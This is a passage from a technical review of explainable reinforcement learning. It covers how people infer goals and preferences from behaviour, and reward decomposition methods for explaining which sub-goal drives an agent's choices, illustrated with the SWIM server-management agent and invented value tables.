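| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In a model with one fixed goal, a detour could only be noise. That model fitted the first experiment best with β = 0.5, while the model with changing goals fitted best with β = 2. A lower β means noisier choices, so an observer who assumes too simple a set of goals will tend to conclude that the agent is careless.

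The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most clips were easy. It failed on clips where the latest steps fitted A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the alien had earlier ignored the gap.

In the last experiment, 23 people watched an alien's complete paths and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues call the alien's stops subgoals, but they were places to visit rather than aims to balance against one another. People were more likely to infer a stop if it required a long detour, or if paths from different starting points all passed through it. By the same logic, an observer of the SWIM website should learn most from choices that give up a lot of one sub-goal, especially if the agent makes the same sacrifice in different traffic conditions.

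These correlations show that people's judgements rise and fall with the model's, but they don't show that the judgements are correct. The researchers also chose β and the other settings to match the judgements, although they checked the fit on held-out data. Everyone has experience of walking around walls, but few people have comparable intuitions about what a server or a dimmer does.

### How people infer preferences from menus

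A choice between bags of candy is closer to the SWIM agent's situation, because the observer sees all the options. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, asked 85 students to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. For 43 students the items were candies. For the other 42 they were electric shocks to different parts of the body, and the students judged how well the chooser tolerated X.

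Students treated choosing a bag with only candy X over a bag of four other candies as the strongest evidence that the chooser liked X. Choosing X and three other candies over a single candy was weak evidence, since almost anyone would do that.

The model again combined Bayes' rule with Boltzmann choice, with β fixed at 1. A bag's value was the sum of the values of its contents, and the candidates were all possible combinations of values instead of a short list of goals. The model was not fitted to the students' answers, but its ranking correlated with their average ranking at 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks.

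Jern and colleagues also tested a version that considered only how likely each choice would be if the person liked X best. Its correlations were −0.51 for candies and −0.28 for shocks. Someone who likes X best will take it when it is the only option, but so will everyone else, so that choice doesn't show a preference for X. An engineer who reasons that removing a server is "what a cost-cutting agent would do" makes the same mistake unless they also ask what an agent with another goal would have done.

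A choice is no evidence of whether the chooser wanted X if there is only one option or if every option contains X, so the model ranks these cases equally. Students, however, ranked the cases with one option lower, perhaps because it was obvious that nobody had chosen anything.

Although the model agrees with the average, each person may not reason like it. Students' rankings of shocks varied considerably. For 21 of the 39 students whose shock rankings the researchers analysed, a single feature of the choices, fitted to that student's answers, predicted the ranking better than the model did. Some people may use shortcuts, particularly when every option is unpleasant.

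A second experiment, with 160 people, compared the effects of chosen and forgone items. Rejecting more items and choosing fewer items alongside X should both be stronger evidence of liking X. In the hardest case, these principles conflict. Lee takes a bag with X and A, rejecting a bag with B and C and another with D and E. Rachel takes X alone, rejecting C alone and E alone. Lee gives up more items, but he may have wanted A. The model's prediction and the participants' answers both slightly favoured Rachel as the one who likes X more. In all eight comparisons, people's average answer went in the direction the model predicted.

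A third experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. If Rachel always takes the best option, seeing her make the same choice again adds no evidence. But the 30 participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence. That is sensible when judging people, who are inconsistent, but it could mislead someone watching an agent that almost always takes its highest-valued action. Such an agent will repeat a choice whenever the same state recurs, unless it has learned something since.

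Jern and colleagues acknowledge that their formula handles duplicate options badly. In the server example, suppose the menu lists adding a server in either of two identical rooms as separate actions. If the agent removes a server, the formula then gives the cost goal a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.88, although the agent has rejected nothing new. The probability therefore depends on how the menu's writer lists the alternatives.

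### Watching agents that are still learning

Unlike the aliens and candy buyers, an agent in training is still learning how to reach its goal, so its early choices may reflect poor value estimates more than the goal itself. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied how people interpret such agents. The researchers began by interviewing nine people, five of whom had some exposure to reinforcement learning. The participants thought aloud while watching an agent learn FrozenLake, a game in which a figure must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The researchers identified four themes in 264 statements: the agent's goals, its knowledge, its decision-making and its learning mechanisms.

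They then recruited 34 people online to watch two simulated robots, one cleaning a room without breaking the furniture and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table. The robots used different learning algorithms. Participants saw clips from the beginning, middle and end of each robot's training and answered open questions about each theme. Their 816 answers contained 1,105 separate statements, which fell into these groups:

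| Theme | What observers inferred |
| --- | --- |
| Goals | completing the task; doing it well, for example quickly or safely; learning about the environment; no goal |
| Knowledge | of the task; of how to carry it out; of the environment; none |
| Decision-making | undirected; based on experience; based on expected outcomes; none |
| Learning mechanisms | exploring; feedback; reasoning; none |

Observers projected some of the goals onto the agent. In the interviews, one observer inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", but its reward did not include safety. Falling into a hole ends the game without a reward, so an agent trained only to reach the exit also learns to avoid holes. The observer may have noticed this behavior and mistaken a means of reaching the exit for a separate goal.

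Participants inferred extra goals even when they had been told the rewards. Hilpert and colleagues described each robot's objectives and rewards to the online participants before showing them the clips. The robot with the medicine earned reward for reducing distance and a large bonus for delivery, yet participants also thought it aimed to place the box safely for the patient. The story about a patient probably encouraged this inference. People add goals of their own, which an observer applying Bayes' rule to a fixed list of goals would not consider.

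Observers also said that the agents were trying to learn about their environment. Random exploration produces the same early wandering without any such goal, though it is natural to read one into it. These statements had almost disappeared by the final clips. An observer who allows for changing goals could easily conclude that the agent had switched from investigating to working, when its reward had stayed the same and only its skill had changed.

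People noticed that growing skill, and their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over time and reflected which robot was ahead at each stage. The study does not show whether they were as good at identifying goals, because Hilpert and colleagues sorted the statements by theme and did not score them as right or wrong. The online questionnaire also asked about each of the four themes by name, so its answers cannot show how often people would think about an agent's goals unprompted.

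## Computing which sub-goal each action serves

Developers, unlike outside observers, can change how the agent learns. With reward decomposition, the agent estimates separately how much satisfaction, revenue and cost each action will bring, so a developer can see what a choice gained and gave up. Researchers at first split rewards mainly to speed up learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) used the split to explain choices, and Feit and colleagues built XRL-DINE, their dashboard for the SWIM agent, on that work.

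### One value estimate per sub-goal

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives a single number after each action. With reward decomposition it receives a list of numbers, one for each reward channel. SWIM has three channels and, leaving deductions aside, the total reward is

R = 4 · R_satisfaction + 2 · R_revenue + 1 · R_costs.

Feit and colleagues chose these weights by experiment, mainly so that no channel would dominate so strongly that the others never affected a choice. SWIM therefore demonstrates trade-offs well, but a reward function not tuned this way may produce far fewer of them.

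For each channel c, the agent estimates Q_c(s, a), the future reward in that channel after taking action a in state s. The channel values add up to the ordinary action value:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

The equation is exact for any fixed policy, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Here are some invented values for one state, with the weights already included:

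| Action | Satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 11.0 |
| Add server | 9.8 | 4.5 | −3.6 | 10.7 |
| Remove server | 8.0 | 3.7 | −2.6 | 9.1 |

The agent does nothing, since 11.0 is the highest total.

Juozapaitis and colleagues use an update rule with two steps. After taking action a in state s, the agent has a reward r_c for each channel and a new state s′. It first adds up the channel values of every action in s′ and finds the action a⁺ with the highest total. It then moves each estimate Q_c(s, a) towards

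r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺).

Every channel uses the same a⁺. Suppose the agent has just arrived in the state shown in the table, with γ = 0.9 and a revenue reward of 0.5. The agent will do nothing next, so the revenue target is 0.5 + 0.9 · 4.0 = 4.1. If it were about to add a server, the target would be 4.55.

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each channel's estimates converge to the correct values for the optimal policy if the agent stores its estimates in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not cover the SWIM agent, which follows the same rule but uses neural networks. Juozapaitis and colleagues also tested a linear network in a small grid world where they could calculate the true channel values, and its estimates ended up almost exactly right. But that network could store a separate number for every square and action, as a table does, so the result is no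 evidence that the estimates of a network like SWIM's are accurate.

### Comparing two actions

To explain why the agent preferred one action to another, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the channel values of the rejected action from those of the chosen one. They call the result a reward difference explanation. For the choice to do nothing, the differences are:

| Channel | Compared with adding a server | Compared with removing a server |
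| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Revenue | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Costs | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Total | +0.3 | +1.9 |

A positive number is a reason for doing nothing, and a negative number is a reason against it. Running costs are the main reason for not adding a server, and satisfaction is the main reason for not removing one.

With many channels, such a list becomes hard to read. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to the reasons that are enough to settle the comparison. Finding it takes four steps:

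1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. Against adding a server, the only one is revenue, so the sum is 0.5.
2. Find the smallest set of positive differences that adds up to more than this. Running costs, at 0.6, are enough alone.
3. Add up that set again without its smallest member. Here nothing remains, so the sum is 0.
4. Find the smallest set of negative differences whose combined size exceeds the result of step 3. Here that set is revenue.

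The explanation is therefore that the agent did nothing instead of adding a server because the saving in running costs outweighed the loss of revenue. The last two steps show why every reason in the positive set is necessary. The explanation omits satisfaction because its 0.2 was not needed and would not have been enough by itself. When doing nothing is compared with removing a server, the same steps give satisfaction as the reason for doing nothing and costs as the reason against it.

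Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing with eight reward channels. Four of these were shaping rewards, which developers add to guide learning, such as a reward for moving closer to the pad. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the minimal sufficient explanations consisted of shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad. The rewards for crashing and landing safely hardly affected the agent's decisions there or elsewhere.

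That finding matters to a developer because it means that either the shaping was changing what the agent should do or the estimates were wrong. Potential-based shaping never changes the best policy, and correct estimates would have given it the same value for every action in a state, so it would have cancelled out of every comparison.

### Crediting a choice to a sub-goal

For the current state, the XRL-DINE dashboard shows a stacked column for each action, with one segment per channel, so the user does not have to pick two actions to compare. Feit and colleagues offer two versions of this chart. One of them, absolute dominance, shows the channel values as they are. In the invented example, satisfaction has the largest value for all three actions, even for removing a server, which is the worst of the three for satisfaction. Absolute values mostly reflect how good or bad the situation is,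 whatever the agent does.

Relative dominance removes that common part by subtracting each channel's lowest action value from its other values. The lowest values here are 8.0 for satisfaction, 3.7 for revenue and −3.6 for costs.

| Action | Satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Add server | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Remove server | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

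Under relative dominance, satisfaction accounts for 2.0 of the 2.9 points for doing nothing. But satisfaction favored doing nothing over the closest alternative, adding a server, by only 0.2, which was not enough to offset the 0.5 lost in revenue. Running costs were the deciding factor in that comparison, as they were in the SWIM agent's decision at step thirteen.

The two answers differ because relative dominance compares each action with an imaginary one that combines the lowest value for each sub-goal. The lowest satisfaction and revenue values come from removing a server, but the lowest costs value comes from adding one. An action that the agent would never take can therefore change the credit. Suppose the agent could also lower the dimmer, with values of 10.2 for satisfaction, 1.0 for revenue and −3.0 for costs. The total is only 8.2, so the agent still does nothing. But the lowest revenue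 value falls to 1.0, which raises the revenue credit for doing nothing from 0.3 to 3.0. Revenue now gets more credit than satisfaction, although the values of the other three actions have not changed.

This could happen on the real dashboard, because Feit and colleagues added a fixed penalty to every channel for illegal actions. At step thirteen the dimmer was already at 0, so lowering it was presumably illegal. If so, the penalty may have set the lowest value in some channels and inflated their segments for all the other actions.

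Saying which sub-goal an action serves therefore requires stating what the action is compared with, and this also applies to the alternatives the agent rejected. For example, relative dominance credits the rejected action of adding a server mainly to satisfaction, at 1.8 of 2.6 points. But compared with the action the agent chose, adding a server would have lowered satisfaction slightly and served only revenue.

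One can also ask which sub-goals the choice depended on by leaving out one channel at a time:

| Channel left out | Total: do nothing | Total: add server | Total: remove server | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Remove server |
| Revenue | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.4 | Do nothing |
| Costs | 14.0 | 14.3 | 11.7 | Add server |

The agent did nothing because the satisfaction sub-goal kept it from removing a server and the running-costs sub-goal kept it from adding one. This explanation is probably more useful to a developer than the name of a single sub-goal.

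A similar calculation shows how much the weights would have to change to produce a different choice. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) keeps the weights separate from the channel estimates, so a developer can try other weights on the same estimates. In the example, adding a server would score higher than doing nothing if the developer raised the weight on revenue from 2 to more than 3.2, or lowered the weight on costs from 1 to less than 0.5. These figures hold only if the agent follows its original policy after this choice. An agent trained with the new weights would also choose differently in other states, which would change the channel values.

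### What a channel's preferred action means

Each channel has a highest-valued action. In the example, this is doing nothing for satisfaction, adding a server for revenue and removing one for costs. Metzger and colleagues call the channels "sub-agents" and describe this action as the one the sub-agent would have chosen in isolation. Their dashboard expresses this in a first-person sentence: to reach one goal I should choose this action, but it is currently more important to choose another action for another goal.

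Under the update rule of Juozapaitis and colleagues, the revenue value of adding a server is the revenue expected if the agent adds it now and then follows its joint policy, which balances all three sub-goals. An agent interested only in revenue might therefore not add a server, although the wording suggests it would.

SWIM's formulas show how large the gap can be. Revenue depends on the request rate and the dimmer. The request rate comes from recorded traffic, which the agent cannot influence, and the number of servers does not appear in the revenue formula. An agent that maximized only revenue would turn the dimmer up to 1 and leave it there, however long visitors had to wait. Yet between steps 2 and 13 of the example, the revenue channel ranked adding a server highest. This makes sense if the joint policy continues afterwards, because with more servers that policy can raise the dimmer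 without making visitors wait too long.

This example uses invented numbers to show the difference. Suppose the dimmer is either off or on and brings in 1 extra unit of revenue for each step it is on. Let γ be 0.9 and ignore the deduction for changes. On a busy site, the joint policy turns the dimmer off one step after anyone turns it on. If the agent adds a server, the joint policy turns the dimmer on three steps later and leaves it on.

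| Behaviour after this action | Revenue value of turning the dimmer on | Revenue value of adding a server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint policy | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| Best policy for revenue alone | 10.0 | 9.0 |

Under the joint policy, the revenue channel favours adding a server. But if revenue were the only aim, the agent would turn the dimmer on at once and keep it on, so adding a server first would waste a step.

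The numbers in the last row come from a different update rule, which van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. Each channel c there has the target

r_c + γ · max Q_c(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ in that channel alone. Each channel thus learns what would happen if the agent pursued only that channel's reward from then on. Its preferred action really is what an agent with that sole aim would do, if the estimates are accurate. But the agent still chooses by the sum of the channels, so none of the channels describes what it will do next.

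Van Seijen and colleagues accepted this because they wanted faster learning, not explanations. In one of their tasks, an agent collects fruit on a grid, and each possible fruit location has its own channel. The value of reaching one fruit depends almost entirely on the positions of the agent and that fruit, so it is much easier to learn than the value of the whole task. Their agent clearly outperformed a standard one with the same network on this task, and a version for the video game Ms. Pac-Man scored above human level.

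The drawback is that the summed values are too high wherever the channels favour different actions. In the server example, the best values in the three channels are 10.0, 4.5 and −2.6, which add up to 11.9. No action is worth more than 11.0, because the agent must choose between doing nothing, adding a server and removing one.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show that such overestimates can keep an agent from ever reaching a goal. Suppose it can reach either of two goals, each worth 1, and reaching one ends the task. With γ = 0.9, waiting one step is worth 0.9 in each channel, because each channel's value is computed as if the agent will go for that channel's goal next. Waiting therefore scores 1.8 in total and either goal scores 1, so the agent waits forever. Random exploration does not fix this, because waiting still has the highest estimated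 value.

Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in their grid world. The agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the run. For staying, the gold channel predicted that the agent could still fetch some gold bars, and the treasure channel predicted that it could still take the treasure. These predictions assumed incompatible futures, but an observer might have wrongly concluded that the agent had no use for treasure.

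The joint rule is better for explaining an agent's actual choices because all its channel values assume the same future actions. This is also true when every channel learns from the actions the agent really takes next. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already shown that independent learning leads to worse behaviour overall and that learning from those actions helps. Juozapaitis and colleagues object that those actions include random exploration, so the channel values describe an agent that performs worse than the one people eventually use.

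*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares two rules that differ only in whether the agent picks the next action separately for each channel or by the sum of the channel values. A chart of channel values looks the same under either rule, so a developer has to check which one the agent uses.

To find out what a revenue-only agent would do, a developer has to train one rather than switch off the other channels of a finished agent. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a method for scaling channels up or down after training, and notes that this is not the same as training with fewer channels. The remaining values are still based on the agent continuing to act as it did before.

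### What the method requires

The total reward must be a sum of the channels, possibly weighted. Each channel can have a complicated formula, like SWIM's satisfaction score with its two bends. But aims in a strict order of priority, like those in SWIM's original utility function, do not fit this form.

The agent must also choose by action values. Feit and colleagues point out that their method doesn't work for policy-based agents, a common type that learns the probability of each action directly. Agents that use action values also normally receive their reward as a single number, so Feit and colleagues had to change the standard interface between agent and environment to pass the reward as a list.

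Somebody, usually the designer, has to define and name the channels, because the agent's behaviour does not determine them. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the reward function's code, identifies meaningful components and rewrites the code to report each one separately. This could save work on a long reward function, but someone who knows the system should still check the division. Feit and colleagues warn that explanations become hard to follow when channels depend on each other. SWIM's deduction for changes is an example, because it lowers the revenue value of adding a server for a reason unrelated to revenue.

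Even when all the estimates are correct, a channel value can also mislead because it adds up rewards from many future steps without showing when they arrive. With γ = 0.9, a value of about 0.18 could mean a small gain now, or a loss of 1 now followed by a gain of 2 five steps later. Adding a server follows the second pattern, so a developer who sees only the sum may think that the agent expects hardly any effect.

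*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) deals with this by also splitting each channel's value by the step at which the reward arrives. For a new server, the result would show early costs followed by a rise in satisfaction. Metzger and colleagues suggested extending their dashboard with RUDDER, an existing method for decomposing delayed rewards, but had not done so at the time of their study.

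### Separate models trained beside the agent

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) train additional models alongside the agent without changing it. Each model, called an influence predictor, learns about one source of reward, such as reaching the goal or falling down the stairs. It learns from the agent's experience but does not affect the agent's actions. The method therefore also works for policy-based agents, including the two in their experiments.

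An influence predictor for source c moves its estimate U_c(s, a) towards

|r_c| + γ · max U_c(s′, a′).

Like the rule of van Seijen and colleagues, this uses a separate maximum for each source, but it also uses an absolute value, which turns a penalty into a positive number. The predictor for the stairs estimates how soon and how surely the agent could fall down them if it tried. In the simpler of the two experiments γ was 0.5, so the influence of an object roughly halves with each step of distance. This influence measures how close the object is more than how much harm the agent expects from it. An agent that never slips could walk right past the stairs without losing any reward, but the predicted influence would still be strong.

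A user gets an explanation by asking why the agent didn't take some other action. The system simulates both courses of action, averages each predictor's values along the two paths and puts any clear difference into a sentence. An explanation might be that the upward path leads through a region influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, so going down seems safer. The method requires a good simulator, and the designer must write a phrase for each source of reward.

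Because the predictors are separate from the agent, they can be wrong about it. To test them, Alabdulkarim and colleagues added up the positive influences for each action and subtracted the negative ones. The agent took the action with the highest total in 72% of cases in a grid world and 73% in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Agreement in the grid world rose above 90% where the influences were strongest.

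In Crafter, the combined influences also followed the agent's own estimate of how good each state was, with an average error of about 3%. But in the server example, doing nothing beats adding a server by less than 3% of its value, so an error of that size could reverse the choice. Even a correct total doesn't show that the division among sources is correct, since errors in two predictors can cancel.

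Alabdulkarim and colleagues then tested whether the explanations helped people. Both of their experiments had comparison groups, which the SWIM study lacked. In the grid world, 81 people predicted which way the agent would go around obstacles, some of which were dangerous. The experimenters made sure that everyone's first guess was wrong, so that they had something to learn from the explanation, and counted only the next two guesses.

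| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
| --- | --- |
| Experiential Explanation | 86% |
| Average action value of each path | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference from the group without an explanation was statistically significant.

The Crafter experiment had 96 participants and used fifteen influence predictors and an agent whose task was to find a diamond. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that knowing Minecraft would not help. Participants made one prediction before seeing an explanation and another afterwards, in a new situation.

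| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiential Explanation | 41% | 72% |
| The agent's value for each option | 28% | 28% |
| None | 38% | 34% |

This time the improvement over both other groups was significant. People who had seen Experiential Explanations were also better at ranking the factors that affected each option.

The result is less surprising than it looks, because the correct answers depended on which predictor had the highest value, and only one group received an explanation that named the predictors. The other groups received only two numbers or nothing. The experiment shows that people can use a list of reward sources to predict what an agent will do, but it did not compare influence predictors with reward decomposition. It also didn't test whether participants understood the agent's ultimate goal. One person in the Experiential Explanation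 group answered every question correctly and still complained of not knowing the agent's goal.

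## Selecting the decisions and alternatives to ask about

Channel values let a developer compare any decision with any alternative, but there are far too many comparisons to look at. Feit and colleagues tried their dashboard on 62,000 time steps of the SWIM website. The agent rejected four actions at each step, which makes 248,000 comparisons. A developer would learn little from many of them, because the choice involved little trade-off between the sub-goals or repeated a trade-off from a few steps earlier.

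Because reward decomposition doesn't show which decisions are worth examining, Feit and colleagues combined it with a method for finding informative moments in an agent's history.

### Finding moments worth showing

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, introduced that method. An interestingness element is a pattern in the agent's record that marks a moment as potentially informative. Their program looks for four kinds:

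| Basis | Moments selected |
| --- | --- |
| Frequency | situations the agent met very often or very rarely |
| Certainty | situations in which it nearly always took the same action, or took many different ones |
| Value | maxima, worth at least as much as anything that could come next, and minima, worth no more than anything that could come next |
| Sequences | the likeliest path from a minimum to a maximum |

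To measure certainty, the program calculates how evenly the agent spread its choices over the N available actions:

evenness = −Σ p(a) · ln p(a) / ln N,

where p(a) is the share of visits to a situation in which the agent took action a. The result is 1 if the agent took all actions equally often and 0 if it always took the same one. The program also avoids near-duplicates by preferring clips that differ from one another.

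Sequeira and Gervasio tested the method on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and jumps across a river on logs to reach a lilypad. They trained three agents. The first played well and reached level 4.6 on average. The second saw cars from so far away that it lingered on the road, and it reached level 2.0. The third lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, compared with 200 for the others, while reaching a lilypad earned only 5,000. It never crossed the river or got past level 1.

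The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of video summary, each showing all three agents side by side. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each. People then judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels, and whether it needed help. The table shows how far their view of the agents' relative abilities was from the truth, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible mismatch).

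| Summary | Reaching advanced levels | Needing help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maxima only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Frequent situations only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Frequent and rare situations | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of every kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Summaries that showed only one kind of clip gave inconsistent results. Clips of frequent situations, for example, let people judge perfectly which agents could reach advanced levels but gave them the worst idea of which agents needed help. Summaries that combined opposite kinds of clips worked much better. Those with one clip of every kind did not, and they left people least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether the summaries changed people's answers, but not whether these differences in accuracy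 were larger than chance would produce.

None of the summaries showed people how limited the river-avoiding agent was. They thought it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was getting onto the logs. The scoring made this harder to detect, because Sequeira and Gervasio judged where an agent needed practice by how often it died in each region. An agent that never enters the river never dies there, so people who correctly answered "river" scored lower. The agent avoided the river because of a badly chosen penalty, which a chart of channel values at the riverbank would probably have revealed.

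### Where a channel and the agent disagree

The measure of certainty is of little use for an agent like SWIM's. Once learning has settled, the agent takes its highest-valued action almost every time, so nearly every situation counts as certain, even when another action was almost as good. Feit and colleagues therefore apply the measure to action values instead of past choices, an option that Sequeira and Gervasio had mentioned.

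In the version of the dashboard that the software engineers used, this produces a flag called "Uncertain Action". Metzger and colleagues define it in a confusing way: an action is uncertain if its value is very different from the values of all the alternatives. One would normally call a choice uncertain if the values were close together. Feit and colleagues call the same flag "Important Interaction", and their description makes the rule clear. XRL-DINE flags a decision if, for at least one channel,

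1. the channel's normalised action values are unequal enough to pass a threshold, ρ, and
2. the channel's highest-valued action is not the one the agent chose.

The flag therefore marks a decision where the agent did not follow a clear preference in one channel. The agent's total values may or may not have been close.

Feit and colleagues do not say how they normalise the values, some of which are negative. Suppose they turn each channel's values into shares that add up to 1, and that inequality is 1 minus evenness. With five actions, if one has 60% of the total and the others have 10% each, the inequality is 0.24. If one has 70% and the others have 7.5% each, it is 0.36. The default threshold of 0.3 lies between the two. Dividing all of a channel's values by a thousand would leave the shares unchanged, so the rule could flag a preference that hardly affects the total reward.

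XRL-DINE also marks each "Reward Channel Extremum", a state that is unusually good or bad for one channel. A separate neural network predicts the state that would follow each of the five actions. A state's value for a channel is the channel's highest action value in that state. The current state is a minimum for the channel if its value is lower than that of every predicted next state, and a maximum if its value is higher than all of theirs. The difference must exceed a second threshold, φ, which is 0.1 by default.

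An extremum shows a developer when to look, but not which alternative to ask about. It also depends on the network's predictions, which are poor until the network has trained on enough data. A channel's estimate of a state's value is optimistic, because the agent may not take that channel's highest-valued action next.

Feit and colleagues measured how the thresholds affect the number of flags by filtering one recorded run of 62,000 steps with different settings. Depending on ρ, XRL-DINE flagged from almost none to all of the decisions. Raising φ reduced the number of extrema.

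The rule flags a decision only if some channel favoured another action, so a rate of 100% means that this happened at practically every step. This is unsurprising, because one channel rewards having fewer servers and another benefits from having more. On SWIM, ρ therefore selects the conflicts in which a channel's preference was most lopsided, rather than separating decisions with a conflict from those without one. A developer can't tell from the number of flags how often the sub-goals "really" conflict.

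### Twelve steps on the website

A stretch of the SWIM simulation ending at step 13 shows these flags in use. The satisfaction reward dropped after the agent shut down two servers. It recovered when the agent lowered the dimmer at steps 4 and 6, which reduced revenue. From step 7 to step 13, the agent chose No Adaptation.

The revenue channel favoured adding a server throughout steps 2 to 13, and the costs channel often favoured removing one in the second half of that period.

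For each flagged decision, the dashboard fills the four blanks in its first-person sentence: the sub-goal the agent passed over, the action that would have served it, the action the agent chose, and the sub-goal that contributed most to that choice. At step 13, the best action for each of two channels differed from the agent's choice, so the template yields two sentences. For revenue, the agent should have added a server, and for running costs, it should have removed one, but in both cases doing nothing was more important for user satisfaction.

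Both sentences follow the template correctly, but together they mislead. Running costs appear only as a sub-goal that the agent passed over, although they were decisive in its choice not to add a server. The template has no blank for this because its last blank always names the channel with the largest contribution.

A developer who asked about all twelve steps would also get much the same answer about revenue each time. It makes more sense to ask about decisions where something changed. Asking about step 4 shows why the agent lowered the dimmer as traffic rose. At step 13, adding a server came a close second, and the agent added one at step 14, so the developer can compare the channel values at the two steps to find out what changed its choice. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, describes comparing one thing at two times as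 a type of contrastive question.

The engineers in the user study worked with 21 steps from this part of the simulation, and Metzger and colleagues fixed both thresholds at their defaults. The study therefore doesn't show whether developers can choose good thresholds themselves.

### Choosing the alternative

After picking a decision, the developer still has to pick an alternative. Here is the earlier invented example again, in which the agent does nothing, with one more action added:

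| Action | Satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing (chosen) | 10.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 11.0 |
| Add server | 9.8 | 4.5 | −3.6 | 10.7 |
| Remove server | 8.0 | 3.7 | −2.6 | 9.1 |
| Raise dimmer | 7.0 | 4.4 | −3.0 | 8.4 |

The explanation depends on how the developer chooses the alternative:

| Way of choosing | Alternative | Main reason for doing nothing instead | What the alternative would have served |
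| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-highest total | Add server | costs (+0.6) | revenue |
| Highest value in the revenue channel | Add server | costs (+0.6) | revenue |
| Highest value in the costs channel | Remove server | satisfaction (+2.0) | costs |
| A developer expected the recommendations to return | Raise dimmer | satisfaction (+3.0) | revenue |

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) compare the agent's choice with its second-best action, which they assume is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. Their tool, COViz, makes a simulated agent take that action, lets it follow its usual policy for seven more steps, and shows the result beside what the agent actually did. The second-best action is also the right alternative for a developer who wants to know how small a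 change in the weights would alter the decision. But if the two actions are nearly the same, the comparison shows a trivial difference and leaves out the conflict that mattered.

Amitai and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing decisions and alternatives together, favouring decisions after which the two paths end in states of very different value. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used a simpler measure for a driving simulation, the gap between the best and worst action values. This measure would work badly on SWIM, where the penalty for illegal actions could create a large gap. For Pacman, they used the gap between the values of the two best actions, which such a penalty would rarely affect.

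When a channel's highest-valued action differs from the agent's choice, XRL-DINE uses that action as the alternative. This always reveals a trade-off, but the alternative may never have been a serious option. At step 13, for example, the relative values for removing a server added up to less than half the total for No Adaptation. Mentioning removal in the explanation shows which action the running-cost channel favoured, but the decision was hardly close.

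For debugging, the best alternative is usually the action that someone expected. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, people ask for explanations mainly when something seems abnormal or unexpected, and they often leave the alternative unstated. The developer can name it, or a program can predict it if nobody is there to ask. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the researchers trained a simple model on people's earlier choices in an exercise-recommendation task, then used the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose as the alternative. Where there are official guidelines, the recommended action could serve instead. SWIM's original utility function, which puts revenue before savings on servers, provides similar guidance.

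An explanation can also cover every valid alternative when a question names none. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) takes this approach for programs that choose actions by reasoning from explicit beliefs and goals, combining the explanations for all the valid alternatives into one answer. In the example, this would give both running costs and satisfaction as reasons for doing nothing. The combined answer is fuller, but the reader can no longer tell which reason ruled out which action.

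### What a sample of conflicts leaves out

Decisions where sub-goals conflict are the right ones to study if a developer wants to know how the agent trades one sub-goal against another, because a choice that suits every sub-goal doesn't reveal their relative weight. But these decisions are a poor guide to how the agent usually behaves.

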